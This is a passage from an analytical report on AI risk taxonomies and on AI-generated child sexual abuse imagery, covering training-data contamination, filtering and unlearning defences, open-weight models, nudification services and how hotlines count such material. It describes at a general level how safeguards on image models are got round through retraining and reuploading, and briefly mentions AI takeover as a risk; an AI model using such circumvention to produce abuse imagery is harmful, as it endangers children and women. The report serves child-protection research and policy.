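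The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and it splits sexual abuse imagery between two of the subdomains. CSAM is an example of "exposure to toxic content", alongside hate speech and extremism, while "humiliating or sexual imagery" comes under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Neither fits well. The first treats the viewer as the victim, but the main victim is the child in the picture. The second involves gaining a personal advantage over someone, which describes extortion well but not an offender who makes images for his own sexual gratification. Concentration of power fits more clearly in the subdomain "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits".

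In the earlier version, toxic content made up 8% of the listed risks and appeared in 33% of the documents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 5% and appeared in 40%, while power centralization made up 4% and appeared in 41%. These figures show how often the documents mention a type of risk, not how likely or severe it is. They are also of little use for studying abuse imagery, because both subdomains that include it cover many other harms. Measuring how much attention researchers have paid to AI-generated CSAM would require searching the individual entries.

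### Advice for organisations and duties for platforms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI in July 2024, as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use the technology. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", which expressly covers synthetic CSAM and NCII of adults. This category has the same formal status as the others, which include privacy, information security and help with building weapons, including chemical weapons.

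Much of the difference between the NIST list and the EU's Code of Practice comes from the words "makes worse". A risk can be on the NIST list even if older technology already poses it, so nobody has to show that abuse imagery is specific to the most advanced models. But the American list has no legal force, so organisations don't have to act on it, even if they agree with it.

The NIST profile has no category for concentration of power, though it mentions that reliance on the same model in many places could create risks across an ecosystem, which is close to the worry about single points of failure. The omission makes sense because NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative ones from future systems, which excludes much of the concern about political power. The profile also helps organisations manage their own use of AI, and few companies would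 treat their own market success as a risk.

The EU's Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but it applies to online services and not to AI models as such. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year, and again before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act groups the risks into four categories:

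- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, privacy and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

Abuse imagery fits three of the four categories, and the Act's preamble gives CSAM as an example of the first. The Act has no capability test, so a large social network has to consider the spread of fake nudes whether users made them with a frontier model or decade-old photo-editing software. The two EU laws can therefore treat the same picture differently. The company that made the model may be able to argue that the picture is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, but the platform on which it spreads cannot make that argument.

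Under Recital 118 of the AI Act's preamble, when a very large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service, regulators should presume that the platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the corresponding duties in the AI Act. This presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A chatbot inside a social network could thus come under the broader categories.

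Concentration of power is not one of the four categories. A platform's size triggers the duty to assess risks, but size is not itself one of those risks. The closest category is harm to civic discourse and elections, which would cover a platform that influenced a vote but not one that bought up its competitors.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 Lawfare essay that people who think only about misuse and accidents overlook structural risks. Those two categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses a system or the system goes wrong. Structural risks arise when a technology changes the surrounding incentives and balance of power, and when those conditions in turn influence the technology. For example, AI that made it easier to locate nuclear submarines could make nuclear war more likely, even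 if it worked perfectly and nobody misused it.

Concentration of power fits this description well. A company can develop an excellent model, sell it honestly and end up with more influence than any regulator, without any misuse or accident. Investigators who look only for a culprit or a fault will find nothing wrong. A coup carried out with AI would be misuse, but structural changes, such as replacing most soldiers with AI, might have made it possible.

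Structural pressure helps explain why there is so much abuse imagery, even though the imagery looks like plain misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had turned off its emergency braking, partly because they worried that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. Developers of image generators face similar competitive pressure, and punishing individual offenders does not reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

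One objection is that nearly every harm has structural causes, so the category excludes very little. Burglary has them, for example, but police still look for the burglar. Applied carelessly, the idea could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because a company that released an unsafe tool could blame competition. This is a good argument against using "structural" to sort harms into categories. It is less convincing against the essay, which presents structure as something to examine alongside misuse and accidents. For abuse imagery, it makes sense to prosecute the offender and also change the incentives of the company that built the tool.

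### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also worked on the Uuk taxonomy, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by an AI system that people can no longer control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that reinforce one another and weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. She describes a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

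On the accumulative view, concentration of power could be discussed alongside the most extreme risks, even though it may take decades. Each step might look tolerable, and testing any single model would probably not reveal the danger, because it comes from the combined effect of many changes. Regulators would have to monitor institutions and markets as well as models. Uuk and colleagues take a similar view of systemic risks in general and compare them to climate change.

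This argument is much weaker for abuse imagery. Such imagery could add to the damage by driving women out of politics and journalism, or by making people distrust genuine photographs, but no one has shown that these effects bring a society close to collapse. That isn't needed to justify action, because the abuse of a child is reason enough.

A sceptic can object that the accumulative hypothesis is very hard to test. Societies constantly suffer overlapping harms and mostly recover, and almost any problem could count as contributing to some future collapse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the related possibility that many small losses of personal autonomy could add up until they set off broader social effects. It calls this "highly speculative" and says researchers lack methods to detect or measure such combined effects.

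Gradual harms also leave time to notice and correct mistakes, which a sudden takeover might not. In many cases, this is a fair reason to prioritize decisive risks. The reason is weaker for concentration of power, because the people gaining power may use it to weaken the courts, elections and newspapers that would otherwise correct the problem.

The table compares the schemes. The last two come from theoretical arguments, so the placements in those rows are partly a matter of interpretation.

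| Scheme | What decides the category | Sexual abuse imagery | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | What causes the harm | Malicious use | No section; a systemic risk in the 2025 edition |
| Uuk and colleagues | Which large-scale harms academics discuss | No category; possibly fundamental rights | "Power" |
| MIT repository, domain taxonomy | The subject of the risk | Split between toxic content and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" |
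| NIST profile | Whether generative AI creates or worsens the risk | Named within a category for abusive content | No category |
| Digital Services Act | How a very large online service affects people and society | Illegal content, fundamental rights, and gender-based violence and minors | No category; partly civic discourse and elections |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether to look at the last step or the wider conditions | Misuse with structural causes | Mainly structural |
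| Kasirzadeh | Whether an existential catastrophe is sudden or gradual | At most a small contribution to a gradual one | Mainly gradual |

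## How generative models come to produce sexual abuse imagery

By the time someone asks a model for an abusive image, other people have collected its training data, trained it and decided how to release it, and often retrained it or built an app around it. All of these people could have made the image harder to produce. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map eleven kinds of technology that contribute to AI-generated nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), from datasets and models to search engines, advertising and payment services. They object that countermeasures tend to remove a single image, app or model, which another soon replaces. Some safeguards have worked better, though all of them stop working at some point.

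### Abuse images in the training data

Developers of image models need enormous numbers of captioned pictures, many of which they get from the web. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, was one of the best-known public collections. It contained links to about 5.8 billion pictures and the accompanying text, but not the pictures themselves, so anyone training on it had to download them first. Developers trained some of the most popular open-weight image models on parts of it.

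In September 2023, after a tip from another researcher, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the dataset for CSAM. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes four methods. Two compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images. One of these matched only identical files, while the other also matched slightly altered copies. Thiel then looked for pictures that closely resembled the matches, and used classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a type of content. These last two methods can find abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

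LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the links with more than 16 million fingerprints from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others that Thiel supplied. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and thinks that more than half were already dead. LAION had filtered the original dataset for CSAM, but it now says such filters are not reliable enough without fingerprints from expert organisations.

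LAION's upper limit of 2,236 applies only to images that its partners already knew about. According to LAION's figures, the two child-protection organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so a developer who had relied on them alone would have left nearly half of the links in place. Thiel searched only this dataset, as Fortune (2023) noted, and other public collections may contain similar material.

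Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel therefore wanted hosting sites to stop offering an older model that had no effective safeguards, according to Fortune (2023).

Large companies have since found suspected CSAM in their training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data from outside sources. Amazon compared the files with a database of known abuse images and removed the matches before training. It had set the comparison to catch as much as possible, so a high percentage of the matches were false. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected material. Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, and Meta would not say whether it had found any.

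The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, complained that Amazon gave almost no information about where the files came from. Amazon replied that it did not have the details. Its search may have protected its models, but it did little for the children in the pictures because, without those details, nobody could trace the offenders or get the originals taken down.

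It is unclear how much these images affect a model. Thiel's confirmed images amounted to about one link in six million, and he did not measure their effect on the models. Removing abuse images is still worthwhile because nobody should be copying or using them, but it would not stop a model from producing new ones.

### Combining what a model has learned

A model that has seen foxes and violins can draw a fox playing a violin, even if no such picture was in its training data. Likewise, a model that has learned the appearance of children and of adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. Ordinary photographs of children in training data can therefore contribute to the problem too. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 720 Australian and Brazilian children in LAION-5B. LAION could confirm that some, but not all, of the reported links led to private information, and it removed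 all those that matched.

The child-protection group Thorn and others recommend keeping depictions of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to do so. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering would work. They filtered out depictions of children rather than sexual content because "child" is easier to define.

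The first step was to find the pictures with children in them. Researchers tested more than 20 automatic methods on pictures that people had already labelled. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a collection of billions, it would miss millions of pictures with children.

For each of two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, they then trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. Making CSAM is illegal, even for research, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can make it harder to tell whether the person is a child. Human raters judged the results.

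The filtered models were worse at generating a child with glasses, but a user would still have needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one, only a few more than with the unfiltered models. The children looked much older, about 15 on average compared with 7 or 8, but a 15-year-old is still a child. Filtering gave even less protection with the larger dataset, which is a bad sign for commercial models because developers train them on far more data.

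When the researchers retrained the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, most of the remaining protection disappeared. A user then needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted a model to depict a particular child.

A better filter would not solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an existing model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after its training, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after some retraining, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also had side effects. For example, one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models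 made mothers look older.

The researchers acknowledge that these experiments have limits. Most of the pictures showed faces and clothed people, so the results might differ for a model's ability to produce CSAM. The models were small by commercial standards, and the team tested filtering alone, whereas a company hosting a model would normally combine it with other safeguards.

Developers can instead remove the adult content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of image models from one company. The company trained the first on web data that included pornography, filtered adult content out of the data for the second, and appears to have included it again for the third after users complained. On a large model-sharing site, searches for sexual images returned more than 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least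 300,000 for the third.

Filtering may not explain all of this large difference. Users also disliked the second generation because it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the models' design may have played a part. The searches also counted all sexual images, including lawful ones of people who do not exist.

The two studies are compatible because Creţu and colleagues tested what a determined person could do, while Kamachee and colleagues looked at what large numbers of people did when one model was less convenient than another. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a modest obstacle may stop them. It is much less likely to stop committed CSAM offenders, who already break the law and may think a few extra days of work is safer than obtaining photographs of real abuse.

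### Open weights and altered copies

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could turn a short description into a fairly realistic picture. The company kept the model on its own servers, filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished images, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make fake nudes of particular individuals.

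Four months later, another company released the weights of a similar model. The company included an output filter, which checks each finished picture and blocks explicit ones, and set terms of use, but users could get around both. Within months, communities had formed to make NCII with the model. Output filters are therefore useful only when a model runs on the company's own servers.

Developers can also build the restriction into the model itself. They can train a chatbot to refuse requests, and for image models researchers have developed "unlearning", extra training that suppresses the ability to produce certain content. According to Kamachee and colleagues, existing methods make misuse harder without much damage to ordinary pictures. But with most of them, a little retraining can bring the ability back. Some newer methods resist retraining for longer, but researchers have mostly tested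 them on still images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents filtering the training data as a more promising defence against retraining, but it is not yet clear how well that works for image and video models.

Retraining can also teach a model what a particular person looks like. Whoever retrains the model can then share the altered version, and others can use it to make pictures of that person without collecting photographs or knowing how to train a model. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the altered versions on a popular model-sharing site that uploaders had labelled as showing a celebrity. Nearly all of these produced realistic likenesses of real people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Not all the people depicted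 were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The team also manually checked 15,349 altered versions of two model families from this site and one other. About 2,000 were meant to depict real people, and women were the subject of 96% of those.

The count is best read as evidence of how easy it had become to get a tool for making pictures of a specific woman. It does not show how many abusive images people made. For ethical reasons the researchers did not generate any pictures, and some of the versions may have had innocent uses. About 15% had the label "sexy" and very few had a more explicit one, but uploaders had reason to be discreet because the site banned sexual images of real people. The count also leaves out anything people share privately.

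Hawkins and colleagues found that moderation by hosting sites worked much better for CSAM than for NCII. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for CSAM, and the researchers found no models there for making realistic images of minors. For models depicting adults, the rules covered the sample images on display but not what the model could generate, so an uploader only had to choose non-explicit samples. The researchers suggest requiring proof of consent and banning the most active uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 model versions.

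In May 2025 the site banned all models of real people, after pressure from payment companies and new laws. It gave uploaders some notice, and 404 Media reported that users organised to save the models and uploaded 5,000 of them to another large host. That host's rules also forbade such models, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests.

The ban may still have done some good. The 5,000 models that reappeared were a small share of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though people may have kept many others privately. Kamachee and colleagues compare this to online piracy, where removing links to illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% even though the copies still existed. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on abuse imagery in the same way.

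### Nudification tools, companion sites and chatbots

Most people will never download or retrain a model, but the makers of nudification tools do this for them. Ding and Suresh's *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 200 such tools built on openly available models, along with over 1,700 paid services that make fakes to order. One early app, from 2019, could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women.

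These businesses often find customers through mainstream companies. The research firm Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that spam links to such services on online platforms grew by more than 2,000% during 2023. AI companion sites, where users chat with invented characters, have advertised in similar places. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images during the chat. Members of the public had found these sites by clicking on advertisements on major social media platforms. The platforms could have refused the advertisements regardless of who made the model, but it is unknown how much this would reduce the number of images.

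There is better evidence that cutting off payments and technical services changes what a business does. The ban of May 2025 is one example. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a second model-sharing site restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under the same pressure. According to Ding and colleagues, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed after a company withdrew an essential service.

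People can get around such measures by moving to another site. The same site had grown after Reddit banned a deepfake forum with about 90,000 subscribers in 2018, because many of the members moved there. Relying on payment companies is also imprecise. The second model-sharing site restricted pornography in general, including material that harms nobody, and the decision rested with private firms that are not accountable to victims or voters. Payment companies also have no leverage over an offender who runs a free model at home and gives the results away.

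General chatbots have made a separate app less necessary. Ding and colleagues cite reports that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. The abuse was far worse with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which users began using against thousands of women and girls in December 2025. The companies hosted all three models, so open weights were not the problem. The case of DALL-E 2 suggests that a company can prevent most of this abuse if it makes serious use of its control over the model.

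### Video

Realistic video developed in much the same way about three years after still images. Several developers released open-weight video models in 2025, and offenders began using them immediately. Nudification tools, which had worked on still pictures, began to produce sexual videos as well. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. It thinks the new models may partly explain the increase, but says the figure also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

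Kamachee and colleagues counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in sexual and non-sexual posts online. A few families accounted for most of the sexual material, partly because they were popular overall. On one site, the leading family produced 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others. The gap was much larger on Reddit, where the same family accounted for 40% of the search results in sexual forums and 16% in ordinary ones.

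The developer of that family had reported, in one sentence without details, that it filtered its training data for inappropriate content. The other developers mostly published even less. Only one of the ten described testing its model for sexual content, including CSAM. None described testing what its model could do after being retrained, although people often misuse open-weight models by retraining them. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one short reply. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether most of these companies had used weak safeguards or none.

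In *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF calls on the British government to make companies test and safeguard their models before release. Developers cannot lawfully test a model for CSAM by trying to generate it, which is why Creţu and colleagues had to use glasses as a proxy. The British government has agreed to let designated bodies such as the IWF test models, but when the IWF made its appeal in March 2026, companies in Britain had no legal duty to test models before release.

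## How the scale of AI-generated abuse imagery is counted

Published figures on AI-generated abuse imagery count images that someone has found or reported and that an analyst or a company has then classified. An offender who runs an open-weight model at home can produce thousands of images that will not enter any statistic unless he shares them or the police seize his computer. Organisations also count at different steps and in different units, which is how the IWF could report a 14% rise in AI-generated child abuse imagery in 2025, while Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, reported a rise of more than 8,400% over two years.

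### From an image to a number

Suppose a man makes 500 abusive images and ten videos, and posts 40 of the images and all the videos on one web page. Someone reports the page to the IWF, and an analyst confirms that everything on it is illegal. The IWF can count this as one report, one page, 40 images or ten videos. The other 460 images are not counted. If another user copies everything to a new page and someone reports that too, the number of pages doubles, although nobody has made anything new.

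The choice of unit can greatly change the result. According to The Japan Times, the IWF recorded 210 web pages with AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, five times the 42 recorded a year earlier. Those pages contained 1,286 videos, more than 600 times the two found a year earlier.

The IWF gets its material from the public, companies, police and other hotlines, and from its own searches. According to its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026), analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 as CSAM or linked to it. The IWF warns readers not to treat its findings as "a measure of global prevalence". It would find more material if it searched harder, even if offenders produced no more than before.

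Analysts then judge how realistic an image is. UK law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if nobody could tell it from one, and the headline totals include only images that meet this test. The IWF lists cartoons and other obviously artificial pictures separately, and it added 81 AI-generated images to that list in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. It counts a grid of several pictures as one image, and it found 180 AI-generated grids that year.

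Analysts can also fail to notice that AI was involved. They used to look for a glossy, overly polished style, but in 2025 they began seeing AI images that were grainy and badly lit, like many real photographs. Often they recognise a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim. The AI count is probably too low, because analysts count the fakes they miss as ordinary CSAM, a much larger category.

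### The fall in still images

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose about 260-fold, from 13 to 3,443. This increase was larger than the increase in the total, so the number of still images must have fallen.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 8,029 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, made up of 4,586 stills and 3,443 videos. Its total for 2024 and 2025 together is 15,036, which implies 7,007 for 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, leaving 6,994 stills, so the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025.

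| Period | Still images | Videos | Total | Reports containing realistic AI material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 (by subtraction) | 13 | 7,007 (by subtraction) | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 | 491 |

The report counts in The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) suggest one reason for the fall in still images. Analysts found AI material more than twice as often in 2025 as in 2024, but each report contained fewer items on average, about 16 instead of 36. A few very large collections could have raised the 2024 figure, since some creators generate many images of the same child. Some offenders may also have switched to video, and more convincing fakes may have gone undetected. The totals alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

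The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) states that the volume and severity of AI imagery have "increased exponentially", which does not fit the fall very well. The description is fair for videos between 2024 and 2025, but not for stills or the total.

The growth in videos is much more convincing. Analysts found nearly 7,000 AI-generated stills in 2024, so they were already looking for AI material and would probably have found more than 13 realistic videos if such videos had been common. The timing also fits the arrival of open-weight video models in 2025. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, the first examples, in early 2024, were adult pornography with a known child victim's face added. A fully synthetic video followed soon afterwards, but it looked more like a choppy series of photographs.

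Realistic AI videos therefore went from rare to common in the material the IWF finds. The 260-fold increase means little because the starting number was so small. The IWF also reports a more than 550-fold rise in the most severe videos, which must have started from about four videos.

AI-generated material remains a small part of what the IWF finds. In 2025 it made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images and about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos.

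### Growth in 2026

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images, up from 4,512. The 6,310 figure covers only still images, according to *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* report. Comparing it with the 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos would therefore understate the growth in AI-generated material.

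The growth also looks larger when 2026 is compared with 2025 rather than 2024. The IWF found 6,994 stills in 2024, more than in the first six months of 2026. If it finds as many in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the total will be about 12,600, or 80% more than in 2024. That would still be a large increase, though analysts may also have changed where they look.

The figure of 4,512 is 74 lower than the IWF's earlier count of 4,586 stills for the same year. The IWF most likely reassessed some images, since it does revise its totals. For example, in January 2026, its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gave the number of videos as 3,440, three fewer than the later count. The IWF may also have left out some type of image that it had previously included. The difference hardly affects the trend, since the rise would be 38% instead of 40% with the older figure.

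### Severity, sex and age

UK law divides CSAM into three categories by severity. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers the remaining indecent images, such as sexual posing. In 2025 the IWF placed 65% of AI-generated videos in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

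AI-generated material is not always more extreme. AI-generated stills were more likely than other stills to fall into Category A (23% against 15%), but they were also more likely to fall into Category C (64% against 50%). The share of videos in Category A also seems to have fallen during the year. The IWF put 78% of videos from the first half of 2025 in that category (1,006 of 1,286), and subtracting these from the year's totals leaves about 57% for the second half. The IWF does not explain the fall, but one possible reason is that easier tools attracted people who wanted milder material.

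Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in 2025 and in 77% of the others. Among AI-generated images for which analysts recorded age and sex, the share was 98% in both 2024 and the first half of 2026. The difference between AI-generated and other images is too large and consistent to be a quirk of one year's searches. Researchers have found a similar imbalance for adults. Women were the subject of nearly all the altered AI models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand.

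The children in AI-generated stills also look younger than those in other images. The largest group, 44%, appeared to be between 7 and 10, compared with 11 to 13 in other images. The IWF suggests that the physical signs of early puberty may be harder for image generators to reproduce. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and offenders' preferences could produce the same pattern. Analysts see people making and requesting such images of children of every age, and in 2026 the IWF found some of children under two.

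These are percentages of images, and one child may appear in hundreds of them. A single offender who made 500 pictures of the same eight-year-old girl could noticeably change the results for both sex and age. The percentages therefore cannot show what proportion of victims are girls or how old most victims are.

Children who seek help themselves are a different group from those identified in images found online. The IWF and the charity Childline run Report Remove, which lets British under-18s ask for help removing sexual images of themselves. Boys are overrepresented in its reports, and in 2025 boys aged 14 to 17 made up 98% of the victims in its 397 sexual extortion cases. Most of these cases may not have involved AI, but a researcher who looked only at images found online could easily overlook teenage boys whom offenders threaten in private.

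### The million reports that Amazon withdrew

American companies that become aware of CSAM on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports that year, with 61.8 million files attached. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Repeats are common because people keep sharing the same abuse material for years.

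The reporting form has a "Generative AI" box, which its instructions define as content the company believes was generated by AI, but companies also tick it for other reasons. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* lists several. A company might have found known abuse images in its training data, received a written request for CSAM, or caught a user uploading an existing abuse image to a chatbot. Unless the company explains why it ticked the box in a separate text field, these reports can all look alike.

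This caused a serious misunderstanding in July 2025, when *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline saying that AI-generated images were flooding the internet. The next day the newspaper added a correction, which Techdirt quotes, saying that the number also included attempts to create such images. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, because Amazon had sent 380,000 of them after scanning training data and later said that none concerned AI-generated material.

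In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected CSAM in training data. After people reviewed the files, Amazon concluded that only 4,376 of the reports were real CSAM and withdrew the other 99.6% as false positives. Amazon's search for abuse images to delete had therefore produced the largest apparent increase in "AI-related" abuse.

NCMEC's total has changed accordingly. In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave it as 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon. The later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* leaves Amazon's reports out and gives a total of more than 400,000:

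| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
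| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what | More than 200,000 |

The last row grew from 133,000 in the March version to 200,000 in the later one. The March categories added up to about 330,000, some 70,000 short of the total without Amazon, and the increase roughly closes that gap.

Only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly involve AI-generated CSAM that someone had made or possessed, and they are less than 2% of the total. NCMEC's broader figure of 182,000, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. Most of these reports are in the fourth row, and they do not include the user's instructions. Some of these users probably wanted the AI tool to create new abuse images, but others may have wanted it to do something else with the file. A safer description is that NCMEC received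 about 180,000 reports of people making AI-generated CSAM or using existing CSAM with AI tools.

Companies also fail to tick the box when they should. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. The staff's labels are probably the best evidence of how much AI-generated material reaches NCMEC, although the analysts must also miss some convincing fakes. NCMEC gives one total for all three years, so the figure does not show how quickly the number grew.

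Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024, and roughly 300,000 in the second half. Even if most of these did not concern newly generated images, far more companies or users were giving NCMEC reason to record a connection with AI. Pfefferkorn was right about the headlines, but she slightly overstated her conclusion when she wrote in January 2026 that there "never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM" and that such reports were very low in volume.

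### Childlight's rise of 8,400%

Childlight used NCMEC's revised total in November 2026. Its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) opens with an increase of 8,411%, from 4,700 reports in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025. The website describes this as the rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally", which is wrong because the 400,000 includes every kind of AI-related report, and half of those reports had no clear role for AI. "Globally" is easier to defend because, although the CyberTipline is American, 77% of all its reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

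The index is more careful than this label. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), the index warns that reporting practices can make AI-generated CSAM appear to surge. It recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. These categories would help investigators as well as statisticians, because an altered image may lead them to a child who needs help.

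The 2023 count is also a weak starting point for measuring growth. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports that January but gave companies an option to flag AI-generated files only in October, so some of the later growth must come from companies learning to use the option. Amazon's reports may also be counted differently in 2024 and 2025. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it used the AI flag on them, they made up nearly half of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports. The 2025 total excludes Amazon's withdrawn reports.

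Report counts can rise sharply because of changes in reporting alone. In 2024 the United States began requiring companies to report child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new requirement and considers the later figure a more realistic picture of a crime that was already happening. No law changed AI-related reporting in the same way, but new AI companies, new detection systems and growing public concern could have had a similar effect.

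The 8,400% increase therefore measures growth in AI-related reports to NCMEC from 2023 to 2025. The amount of AI-generated CSAM that offenders made could have grown by less, or even by more, because most of it never reaches NCMEC.

### Asking the victims

Surveys can reach people whose images are missing from hotline records. UNICEF, working with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries knew that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The estimate comes from household surveys of children aged 12 to 17, and in some countries about one child in 25 reported that this had happened to them.

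That is far more than any hotline has found. NCMEC, for example, identified just over 275 children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender already had direct access to the child. Both numbers can be right, because NCMEC can identify a victim only if someone reports the image with enough information, whereas a child can tell an interviewer about a picture that never left a class group chat.

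Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight said they knew someone who had been targeted with a fake nude, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. The first figure is less useful for estimating the number of victims, because 30 students may all know the same victim.

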